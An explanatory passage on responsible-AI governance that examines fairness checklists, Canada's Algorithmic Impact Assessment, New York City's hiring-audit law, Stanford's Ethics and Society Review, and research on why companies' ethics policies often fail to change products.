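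The practitioners thought a checklist could turn occasional, informal efforts into a regular process. It could also help an employee who cared about fairness but had no official reason to raise it. The engineer with doubts about the location log would find an item on the launch schedule easier to defend than a personal objection. But the researchers also warned that people might misuse a checklist that did not fit their needs, and that a company's culture could limit its effect. The surgical evidence makes both warnings more credible, since Canadian staff complained that managers had imposed the list and given them little support.

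A general checklist also needs a lot of work before a team can use it. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 AI practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt a fairness checklist to their own products. For instance, an item about groups that might suffer harm is of little use until a team decides which groups matter for its product and how to measure the harm. Adapting the list gave the practitioners a common vocabulary for fairness, but it also created new tasks and disagreements, including about who should be responsible for the process.

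Surgeons adapt their checklists too, and the changes can make them less useful. Some of the Canadian staff told Gagliardi and colleagues that their hospitals had changed who had to be present or where staff completed a section, which could remove the conversation the checklist was meant to start. An AI team could similarly drop the items that would delay its launch and keep the ones it already satisfies. Someone outside the team may need to approve changes to the checklist, as an approval body would approve a release.

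The problem extends beyond this one checklist. Deng and colleagues reviewed industry practice and found that companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but that few of these fit the products and routines of the teams that receive them. Their evidence comes mainly from what people say, since 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers examine people's work with them in its normal setting. Given the Copenhagen findings, practitioners' accounts of a checklist may not match how they use it.

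Neither fairness checklist study measured whether a product changed or treated people more fairly. Both aimed to find out what practitioners needed, so this limits the evidence but isn't a fault in the research. In their scoping study of responsible AI tools, which Madaio also worked on, Berman and colleagues suggest learning from how medicine and education test what works, though they consider both imperfect models for AI.

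The Norwegian trial's design would be practical for companies to copy. A company with 20 teams working on speech recognition could introduce a fairness checklist to a few teams at a time, in random order, until every team had it. Researchers would measure each product's error rates for different accents throughout. No team would have to go without the checklist permanently, and the company could spread out the training.

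Choosing what to measure would be harder than in surgery, where everyone agrees that a death is a bad outcome, because people disagree about how to define fairness, as Berman and colleagues point out. A team might narrow the gap in error rates between accents by making the program worse for the speakers it used to understand best, so the researchers would need to report each group's error rate as well as the gap. Surgeons also already knew how to fix the problems on their list, for example by giving antibiotics at the right time, whereas an AI team that finds a problem may not know how to fix it. The researchers should measure the error rates themselves, because nurses in Copenhagen recorded checklist completion at nearly twice the level seen on the video.

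## Impact assessments and reviews that can stop a release

Staff who skip a checklist can usually carry on with the operation or the launch. An impact assessment has more force if a team can't launch its software or get its money until it completes the assessment. Canada's federal government and New York City have made an assessment a legal condition of using certain software. The organisations these rules cover have published few assessments, and there is little evidence that the rules changed the software. Better evidence comes from Stanford University, which withheld research grants until a panel had reviewed a short statement of each project's risks. The panel sent back 16 of the first 41 proposals, and a few researchers could name something they had changed as a result.

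### Canada's assessment, step by step

Impact assessments began in environmental law. Since 1969 the United States has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, and governments have since applied the idea to privacy, human rights and policing. Assessments are meant to make officials think about harm while they can still change the plan, and to create a written record that makes it easier to hold them to account.

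The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and release the results, before they put an automated decision system into use. The rule applies to software that makes or contributes to official decisions, such as who receives a benefit. For example, a department would have to complete the questionnaire before using a program that approves simple applications for emergency payments after a flood and passes the rest to staff.

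The department first completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It answers 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 20 | 52 |
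| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The system's impact level depends on the percentage of the 169 points it scores. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II to 50 per cent, Level III to 75 per cent and Level IV to 100 per cent. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it can deduct 15 per cent from the system's risk score.

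Suppose the flood program scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the program moves down to Level II. If the department earns only 61, the program stays at Level III. The threshold gives the department a reason to add safeguards, but also to describe its existing ones generously. The department answers the questions itself, though it may have to produce documents to support them.

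Two features of the scoring could make a risky system look safer than it is. First, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk, a department that has never looked for a problem scores lower than one that looked and found it. Second, the scores for each area are added together. A system with the maximum score for both its decision and its impact, and nothing in the other four areas, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and count as a moderate risk. Real systems will score something in the other areas, but a simple program that makes a devastating decision can still get too low a risk level.

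At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the results, and give people a way to challenge a decision. The requirements for peer review and human involvement are stricter at higher levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that departments must always test the data and the model for bias before putting a system into use.

A draft of the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* also requires approval for some systems. Level I systems need none, while Levels II and III need the consent of a government-wide review board. Level IV systems also need specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Under the draft, the assessment of the flood program could therefore stop its release, because people outside the department could refuse approval. The rules departments now follow may assign this power differently.

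The department completes the questionnaire again before the program goes into use, because the finished program may differ from the plan. It publishes this second version in English and French on a government website. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the program's functions or scope change.

The department doesn't have to publish the first version, which would be more useful to anyone trying to find out whether assessments work. With both versions, a reader could see which risks the department had removed during development, though this wouldn't prove that the questionnaire prompted the changes.

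### What is known about compliance in Canada

The directive took effect in April 2019. Early on, the only published assessment was the Treasury Board's own, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, and the Department of National Defence had failed to complete one. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18. Kaye (2024) reported in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the total had reached 22 by August 2024, which works out to about four a year for the whole federal government.

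Nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others do, or it may be better at following the rule. Other assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* cover a mental health benefit for veterans and the part of the ArriveCAN travel app that recognised proof of vaccination.

A low number of assessments would be fine if departments had few systems that needed one. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the government's first register of AI systems, released in November 2025, which lists 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. The 22 assessments equal about 5 per cent of that number, but this is not a compliance rate, because the two counts are 15 months apart and the register includes early projects and tools that may have no part in decisions about anyone.

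Das and colleagues also found that departments use 86 per cent of the registered systems internally. Some of these could still need an assessment. Staff might use an internal tool to sort visa applications, for example, and in 2023 the government extended the directive to internal services. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher would have to work out which of the 409 systems the directive covers and then look for an assessment of each. This is difficult because the register's entries contain little information about how much discretion staff have when they use a system.

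The total may have risen since 2024. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

Even full compliance would not show that the assessments changed anything. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on older kinds of assessment, found that officials often did only a minimal assessment. In the European Union, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, officials tended to start assessing the effects of new regulations late, when they had already developed much of the policy. Dutch officials also started late, which left them little room to consider alternatives. Canada's rule that departments begin at the design phase addresses this problem only if departments follow it, and outsiders can't tell from the published version when the work began.

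### New York City's law on hiring software

Canada's directive applies to the government's own departments, while New York City's Local Law 144 also covers private employers. The city passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

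Local Law 144 requires an audit but doesn't require the software to pass it. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software selects far fewer women than men and keep using the software without breaking that law, although American discrimination law would still apply. The city presumably expects publicity to discourage employers from using such software, since few would want to publish a result like that.

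*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 (4.6 per cent) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3 per cent) a notice.

These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools to select people. Others may have used them but decided that the law did not apply, a decision the law largely leaves to employers. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city counts a tool as substantially assisting if its output is the only factor in a decision, carries more weight than any other factor or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors.

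Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 applications, and a recruiter reads the 50 with the highest scores and chooses whom to interview. The recruiter may believe that her own reading mattered most, but the score alone decided the outcome for the other 950 applicants. An employer that considers only the final choice can conclude that the law does not apply, and it does not have to explain why to anyone.

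The true compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. If 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, the 18 audits would mean that 90 per cent had complied, but if 200 did, only 9 per cent had. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an employer that has nothing to report looks the same from outside as one that is ignoring the law. The city could have avoided the problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement, even if it did not use such tools. An employer that wrongly claimed an exemption would then have made a false statement that an inspector could check.

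More audits appeared later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted about 25 companies that had filed audits by September 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports by early November 2024. The three totals don't form a trend, because Wright and colleagues checked a fixed list of employers, while Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit they could find.

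### What an audit can miss

The published audits compare selection rates only by race and gender, so they provide no information about disabled or older applicants. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

An auditor may also combine data in a way that hides discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance lets a software vendor pool data from several employers, and that its sample calculation appears to merge different jobs too. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

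| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Office | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

For each job, one sex is half as likely as the other to be selected, but the combined figures show equal selection rates. An employer could publish the combined audit in good faith, and a woman who had applied to the warehouse would learn nothing from it about her chances.

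Deng and colleagues, in their review of industry practice, urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Amendments that took effect in Illinois in January 2026 come closer to that. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, the amendments require employers to give notice when they use AI and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way. An employer can't satisfy the second requirement by publishing a document, but somebody still has to find and prove the discrimination.

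### Who checks the employers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. By September 2024 the city had brought no enforcement actions. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks on employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

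The details come from secondary accounts. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. This suggests that the department missed most of the problems the auditors found. It does not mean that about half of the companies broke the law, because one company may account for several instances.

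The department had also received only two complaints in two years, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants probably did not know they had anything to complain about, although they may have been satisfied. They usually can't tell that software rejected them unless the employer notifies them, so an employer that ignores the notice requirement makes a complaint about its software less likely.

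The law nevertheless had some effect before anyone enforced it. Columbia News Service reports that some employers stopped using automated hiring tools altogether. Deng and colleagues note that companies sometimes expand their responsible AI work because they expect regulation, and the New York employers seem to have responded to a similar expectation by dropping the tools. This changed how they hired, but it is less clear whether applicants benefited, since employers that give up the software go back to human recruiters, who can also be biased and don't need an annual audit.

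### Europe's assessment duties

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' impact on people's fundamental rights. In May 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* said that hiring software was likely to qualify as high-risk and that the duties for such systems would begin on 2 August 2026. But the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties, so that date is not a reliable guide to what organisations must do in late 2026. Even if the duties began on time, four months is too short to learn whether they change products.

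The Dutch government has already piloted a similar assessment. In its report on the pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended finding out how the assessment could meet the requirements of the AI Act. It also suggested that public bodies coordinate their assessments, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. This would save work and let a small town benefit from a city's expertise. But the same algorithm can have different effects in two places, for instance if only one lets staff overrule it. A town that copied the city's answers would complete the form without examining its own practice.

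### Stanford's condition for research money

A review at Stanford University avoided several of these problems because it controlled research funding that every applicant wanted. Most universities have a board that protects people who take part in experiments, but under American rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of research on society. A team can therefore build a face recognition program from existing photographs with little or no ethical review.

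In 2020 Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran it, describe its first year in *ESR*. They worked with a university institute that funds AI research. Every applicant had to submit a statement with their grant application, often only about a page long, and the institute released no money until the review was complete.

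In the first part of the statement, researchers described the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the wider world. In the second, they explained how researchers in their field should reduce such risks and which design decisions would put this into practice. The organisers began requiring specific measures because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

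The institute first chose on merit the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two members of a panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then read each proposal, rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. Some applicants received comments and could go ahead, while others had to respond before the panel would recommend their project.

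The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, or 39 per cent of the total. Three of the smaller projects had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of a review's influence, because most researchers will revise their plans if they know they won't be paid until the panel is satisfied. The content of the revisions matters more, and it varied.

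One of the large projects involved AI tutors. The panel asked what would make the software help teachers rather than replace them. It also worried that a program designed to keep students engaged might mostly help those who were likely to stay anyway and do little for those at risk of dropping out. The researchers promised to design the system for a classroom with a teacher present and to test it with different groups of students, both of which an outsider could check.

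Another team wanted to use sensors to detect stress at work. They recognised that an oppressive employer might use the technology to monitor staff, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how they would protect their data, but not what might happen once a company sold the product. The panel accepted a further promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This may influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without those features.

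### What the researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and received answers from 23 projects. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. The percentage and the interval both fit 15 of 26 people, so some projects must have sent more than one answer. All respondents were willing to go through the review again.

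"Influenced" can mean anything from a new research question to an extra sentence in the proposal. Interviews with 16 of the researchers, from 15 projects, give a more precise picture:

| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name a change, but expected some influence | 6 |
| Might have changed the data collection, but had already finished it | 1 |
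| No change | 5 |

Two of the four described significant changes. One of them, an engineer studying how buildings affect well-being, said the panel's strong reaction had led the team to consider making privacy the central question of the research. The other two reported smaller changes in how they worked with local experts and handled privacy and possible misuse.

Four in 16 is a much smaller share than 58 per cent, but it is better evidence because these researchers could say what was different. The true share may be higher, since six others had barely started. A review before funding comes early in most projects, but it came too late for the researcher who had already collected the data.

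Some of the benefit came before the panel had read anything. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the reviewers. This resembles the newspaper test, except that real reviewers were certain to read the statement. The panel also raised ethical issues that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 smaller projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without asking for a response.

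However, panel members suggested ways to reduce a risk for only a few of the projects, and some researchers wanted more help. A medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how much a concern mattered and whether the benefits outweighed it, and that the review had not helped with this.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. They had no comparison group and no measure of what participants thought before the review. A few participants had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. Participants also had a reason to be polite, since they might apply to the same institute for more money.

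Most importantly, the study measured only what researchers planned to do. The review was supposed to continue through researchers' annual reports to the institute, which could be used to check whether the tutoring team had tested its software with different groups. Outside experts could also compare each proposal from before and after the review, without knowing which was which, and judge which design was safer. That would show whether the revisions improved the plan, without relying on researchers' own accounts.

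By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from the review's organisers and Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. In one case, researchers planning a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised while completing the statement that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers and industry, decided existing guidance was inadequate and came back for more advice. This led the organisers to develop guidelines on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

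That is a good example of a short form starting a much longer process. The letter gives no updated figures for how many proposals the panel sent back or how many projects changed, so the first year's figures are still the best source for how often this happens.

### Reviews inside companies

A company has more power over its products than a university has over its researchers, since managers can forbid a launch. Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from June 2022, requires an impact assessment for every Microsoft AI system and a review of that assessment before development starts, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). Canada's rule also requires the first assessment before the system is built. But the standard is Microsoft's own account of what its teams should do, and it doesn't show how often they start building first or whether a review has ever stopped a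 product.

Practitioners also see value in starting assessments early. For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), researchers worked with practitioners on a form for reporting an AI system's possible effects. The participants expected to use it to guide design as well as to demonstrate compliance before a launch. Their expectations are weak evidence of how they will use the form, as the unused sections of many model cards suggest.

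Companies sometimes stop a project, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Google did when it withdrew from the Pentagon's drone contest. But the ethics review that preceded Google's withdrawal became public only because Bloomberg saw the records. Companies can keep such decisions secret or announce the ones that make them look responsible, so we can't tell from the known cases how often reviews change a product.

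Stanford published how many projects its panel had reviewed, sent back and approved, and a company could publish the same counts without naming any unreleased product. It could also report how many reviews took place before development, how many led to a design change and how often a senior manager overruled the reviewers. An outside auditor would need to check a sample, because a company could make any review look effective by counting every small edit as a change.

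A company also has to consider sales when it schedules a review. At the weather company, a reviewer can reject the location log fairly easily while it is still a line in a design document. Once the product manager has promised the data to an advertiser, a reviewer who rejects the log is also asking the company to break a deal.

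## Why engineers who accept a framework may still ship the same product

Everyone at a weather company may agree that its app shouldn't log users' locations, and the app may still ship with the log. Research on technology companies describes many situations like this. Practitioners know more about responsible AI than they did in 2019 and use more of its tools, but their employers still tend to rank this work below launches and revenue. An engineer who objects to a design has a fair chance of getting it changed if the fix takes little work. If the fix would delay a launch or upset a client, she needs the support of a manager who has little to gain by giving it.

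### More awareness, same priorities

The broadest evidence is a review by Deng and colleagues of 161 industry studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies could more often explain why these subjects mattered. Most of these comparisons involve different groups of people, and the later groups may have been more interested to begin with. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

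Before 2022, many practitioners first saw a fairness toolkit (software that compares a model's results for different groups of people) when a researcher showed them one. Since 2023, many have said they already use these toolkits and adapt them to their own work.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in both 2019 and 2025. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and often have to meet product teams' deadlines, which leaves time only for superficial tests. Start-ups find it even harder to make room for the work.

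The figure of 120 counts studies rather than companies, and a study could be counted even if it only mentioned the problem. Deng and colleagues give the same figure for studies in which practitioners lacked expertise, so 120 is probably a rough total. The evidence also comes mostly from interviews, and people whose job is to promote responsible AI may well think it deserves more money.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI products and made one of the toolkits the review discusses. All nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. These ties might have made them too generous about the industry's progress, but they would not explain a finding that companies neglect the work. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning. Researchers have done few such studies inside the companies that build the largest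 generative models.

### Tools that people misread

An engineer with enough time and good intentions can still draw the wrong conclusion from a tool. In a 2020 study included in the review, Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use software that explains a model's behaviour. The data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and found reasons to accept suspicious results.

In a 2022 study led by Deng, participants who considered sex a sensitive characteristic tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a women's college on a job application. Deleting it can also make it harder to check whether the model treats women worse.

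Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the metrics they had picked to argue that their model was fair. If a team tries enough metrics, even an unfair model will probably pass one. With an even chance of passing each of five unrelated metrics, it would pass at least one 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The chance would be lower in practice because real metrics overlap, but a team that chooses its metric after seeing the results can still mislead itself.

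Misusing a toolkit in this way can be worse than never testing the model, because it gives the team a reassuring chart to show a reviewer who asks about bias. Many of the studies recommend better training, which should reduce these mistakes but would not give a team more time before the launch or the authority to delay it.

### Launch dates and performance reviews

Companies often judge their staff by measures that responsible AI work does little to improve. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven were volunteers who did this work outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Product teams tracked figures such as clicks, new users and lost customers, so preventing a harmful launch could add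 nothing to a volunteer's annual evaluation.

Interviewees most often described organisations that acted only after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators. Some used the fear of bad publicity in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about …?" (ProPublica is an American investigative news organisation). This put the newspaper test to a group and gave them some leverage to get more investment.

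In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and their results led the organisation to create a full-time team. But some of the volunteers risked their careers by investigating.

The pressure is greatest just before a launch. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on ethics at technology companies. Interviewees said that colleagues were generally friendly and willing to help, but that product managers controlled the time and money. One summed up a typical response from product teams as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection meant a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage. A release review can also change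 a product most at that stage.

Companies can also demand stronger evidence of harm than anyone could provide. A former intern at a company that made money from users' engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The weather engineer would face a similar problem. Suppose the location log earns $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year, and a leak would cost the company $5 million. To justify deleting the log on financial grounds, she would have to show that the chance of a leak was above 12 per cent a year. She could only estimate that chance, whereas the product manager can read the income off an invoice. The calculation also leaves out any harm to users that the company doesn't have to pay for.

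Someone who raises a concern late may also be blamed for the delay. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who found a problem close to a launch and had to report it. He was not senior enough to make the decision himself, and he said "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made matters worse by breaking up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

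Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out some of the most cautious employees. It may also include too many people with a grievance. The researchers separately asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. This second sample is tiny, but it does not depend on the opinions of ethics staff.

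Companies can change these incentives. In earlier years, people had mostly documented their models on their own initiative. Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which good documentation had become part of some employees' performance targets, and those employees kept up the work even though it took a lot of effort. Many published model cards are incomplete, so it is useful evidence that a performance target can get a form completed, but it doesn't show that the models improved. A documentation target gives employees a reason to describe a model's faults thoroughly, but no additional reason to fix them.

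### What engineers did about their concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns they had at work and interviewed 21 of them. The results suggest that an engineer's success in getting a concern resolved depends heavily on what she is asking the company to give up.

When one engineer reported a possible safety problem in a simulation of construction cranes, his colleagues investigated and found a data entry error. Several crane accidents had been widely reported, so everyone wanted the simulation to be right. But on another project, a client asked for software that rounded off property coordinates, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. The engineer proposed that the program mark borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he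 resigned.

Another interviewee described a case much like that of the weather app. His boss wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times, although most would install it on their personal phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work. A better-written privacy principle would hardly have helped, because the manager already accepted it.

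Some engineers got results by finding a reason that the company cared about. A researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a project on identifying faces and work on checking whether two photographs show the same person, by arguing that they didn't have enough staff for the harder task. A hospital software engineer instead refused to release a rushed update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline him or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

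Refusing to do the work often protects the engineer's conscience without changing the product. One person moved to another project while the original continued. Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. But resignation can stop a project that depends on one person. The engineer who objected to the tracking app later heard that the client had cancelled it after he left.

Many people can't risk losing their jobs by objecting. Participants mentioned children, debts and medical conditions. One pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. Savings or a parent's offer of help made it easier to object, while a friendly boss could make it harder because people didn't want to spoil the relationship.

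The participants had volunteered because they had a concern to report, so the study can't show how common such conflicts are. A 2024 survey described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives some idea, as more than half of 421 developers said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. But people can regret a project they had no doubts about at the time. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Giving engineers more authority would not help with a problem they haven't noticed.

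### How a company can keep a policy and ignore it

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* how a company can pay people to write a policy and then make it hard to follow. Their argument is the source of the idea of decoupling, the gap between formal policy and daily work.

"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many rules and departments because the public, the law or the professions expect them. Meeting these expectations makes it easier to attract money and support, whether or not the rules improve the work. But the rules are general and may conflict with the demands of a particular job. Checking closely whether staff followed them would create a record of every failure, so managers have a reason to inspect very little, keep the goals vague and trust staff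 to sort out the details. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because everyone can assume that colleagues are doing their jobs in good faith.

The theory also suggests that the gap should be widest where outsiders can't easily judge the work. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but a school's teaching is much harder to judge. Similarly, users will notice if the weather app crashes, but most can't tell whether it collects more data than it needs. The article presents a theory without testing it, though the theory fits much of the later evidence.

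Ali and colleagues draw on later work that distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In the first, staff don't follow the policy, as when Copenhagen surgical teams recorded checks that never took place. In the second, staff follow the policy but it does little to produce the intended result, as when auditors certified chemical companies' environmental programmes but pollution did not fall. Stricter inspection could help the surgical teams but not the chemical companies, which already had the required programmes.

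Principles can fail to reach a product for reasons other than commercial pressure. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Many held sincere ethical commitments, but some of their concerns were still narrowed or postponed. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions affect which problems they recognise as ethical. An investigator may concentrate on evidence for a prosecution, while someone who supports survivors may think first about the survivors' safety.

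Such differences can be hidden in decisions that look purely technical. For instance, developers treat some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but those features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer may see the choice of signs as a question of accuracy, although a bad choice could expose people to surveillance. An ethics review of the finished system might never examine that choice. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that removing the profit motive alone would not close the gap.

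### Can a symbolic policy gain force?

Some researchers are more hopeful about policies that begin as public relations. Such a policy gives employees words to quote to a manager and grounds for complaint when the company breaks its own rule. It can also help them find colleagues who share their concerns. Ali and colleagues suggest that determined employees can use these advantages to close the gap between policy and practice. Even Meyer and Rowan observed that people who keep up an organisation's façade also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage".

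Corporate privacy work is an encouraging precedent. Rakova and colleagues describe research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that broadly worded privacy laws led companies to rely on the judgement of their own privacy specialists, which gave the specialists more independence and power. Vague wording usually makes a rule easier to ignore, but here it helped the specialists because companies needed somebody to interpret the laws. However, a company can rewrite its own principles more easily than it can change a law.

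The review by Deng and colleagues offers some support for this view. In early studies, developers found bias by chance or discussed it informally. More recent studies describe regular fairness tests, specialist jobs, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. Companies would have had little reason to introduce these measures if policies always remained symbolic.

However, the policies may not have caused the change. Privacy laws came into force during the same period, companies expected more regulation, and some customers began asking for explanations of how models worked. Any of these could have led a company to hire specialists even if it had published no principles. Deng and colleagues' evidence also doesn't show how many products the new procedures changed.

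Companies could also adopt the new procedures without changing the work itself. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American companies that set up personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts came to treat the procedures as evidence of good conduct, even when the companies' practices had not changed. An AI committee could protect a company in the same way. Some studies in the review found that algorithm review boards were rare and often lacked clear authority. Continuing complaints that responsible AI work is a low priority also suggest that companies have created jobs in this area faster than they have given power to the people who hold them.

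Individual cases test more closely whether a framework's wording helps. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, who worked in the aid sector, worried that a job-matching service did not vet employers properly. He quoted his organisation's code of ethics to senior managers and asked them to spend more on the problem or slow down. A director replied that he couldn't fire the interviewee, but that the interviewee's career in the sector was "pretty much over". Another participant's company had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. This gave employees a specific right to refuse the work without persuading anyone that it was wrong, although the company could still assign it to somebody else.

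Some skilled advocates avoid the vocabulary of ethics. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. The researcher who changed the face recognition project also won his case by talking about staffing. These examples count against the idea that employees' main problem is not having the right words.

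Allies seem to be more useful than a framework. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examines 150 documented collective actions by technology workers, including several successful campaigns. These cases can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because failed attempts are less likely to leave a record. But a company can replace one engineer more easily than a large group. Google's employees got the company out of Project Maven before it had any AI principles, and had less success in 2026, when it had them.

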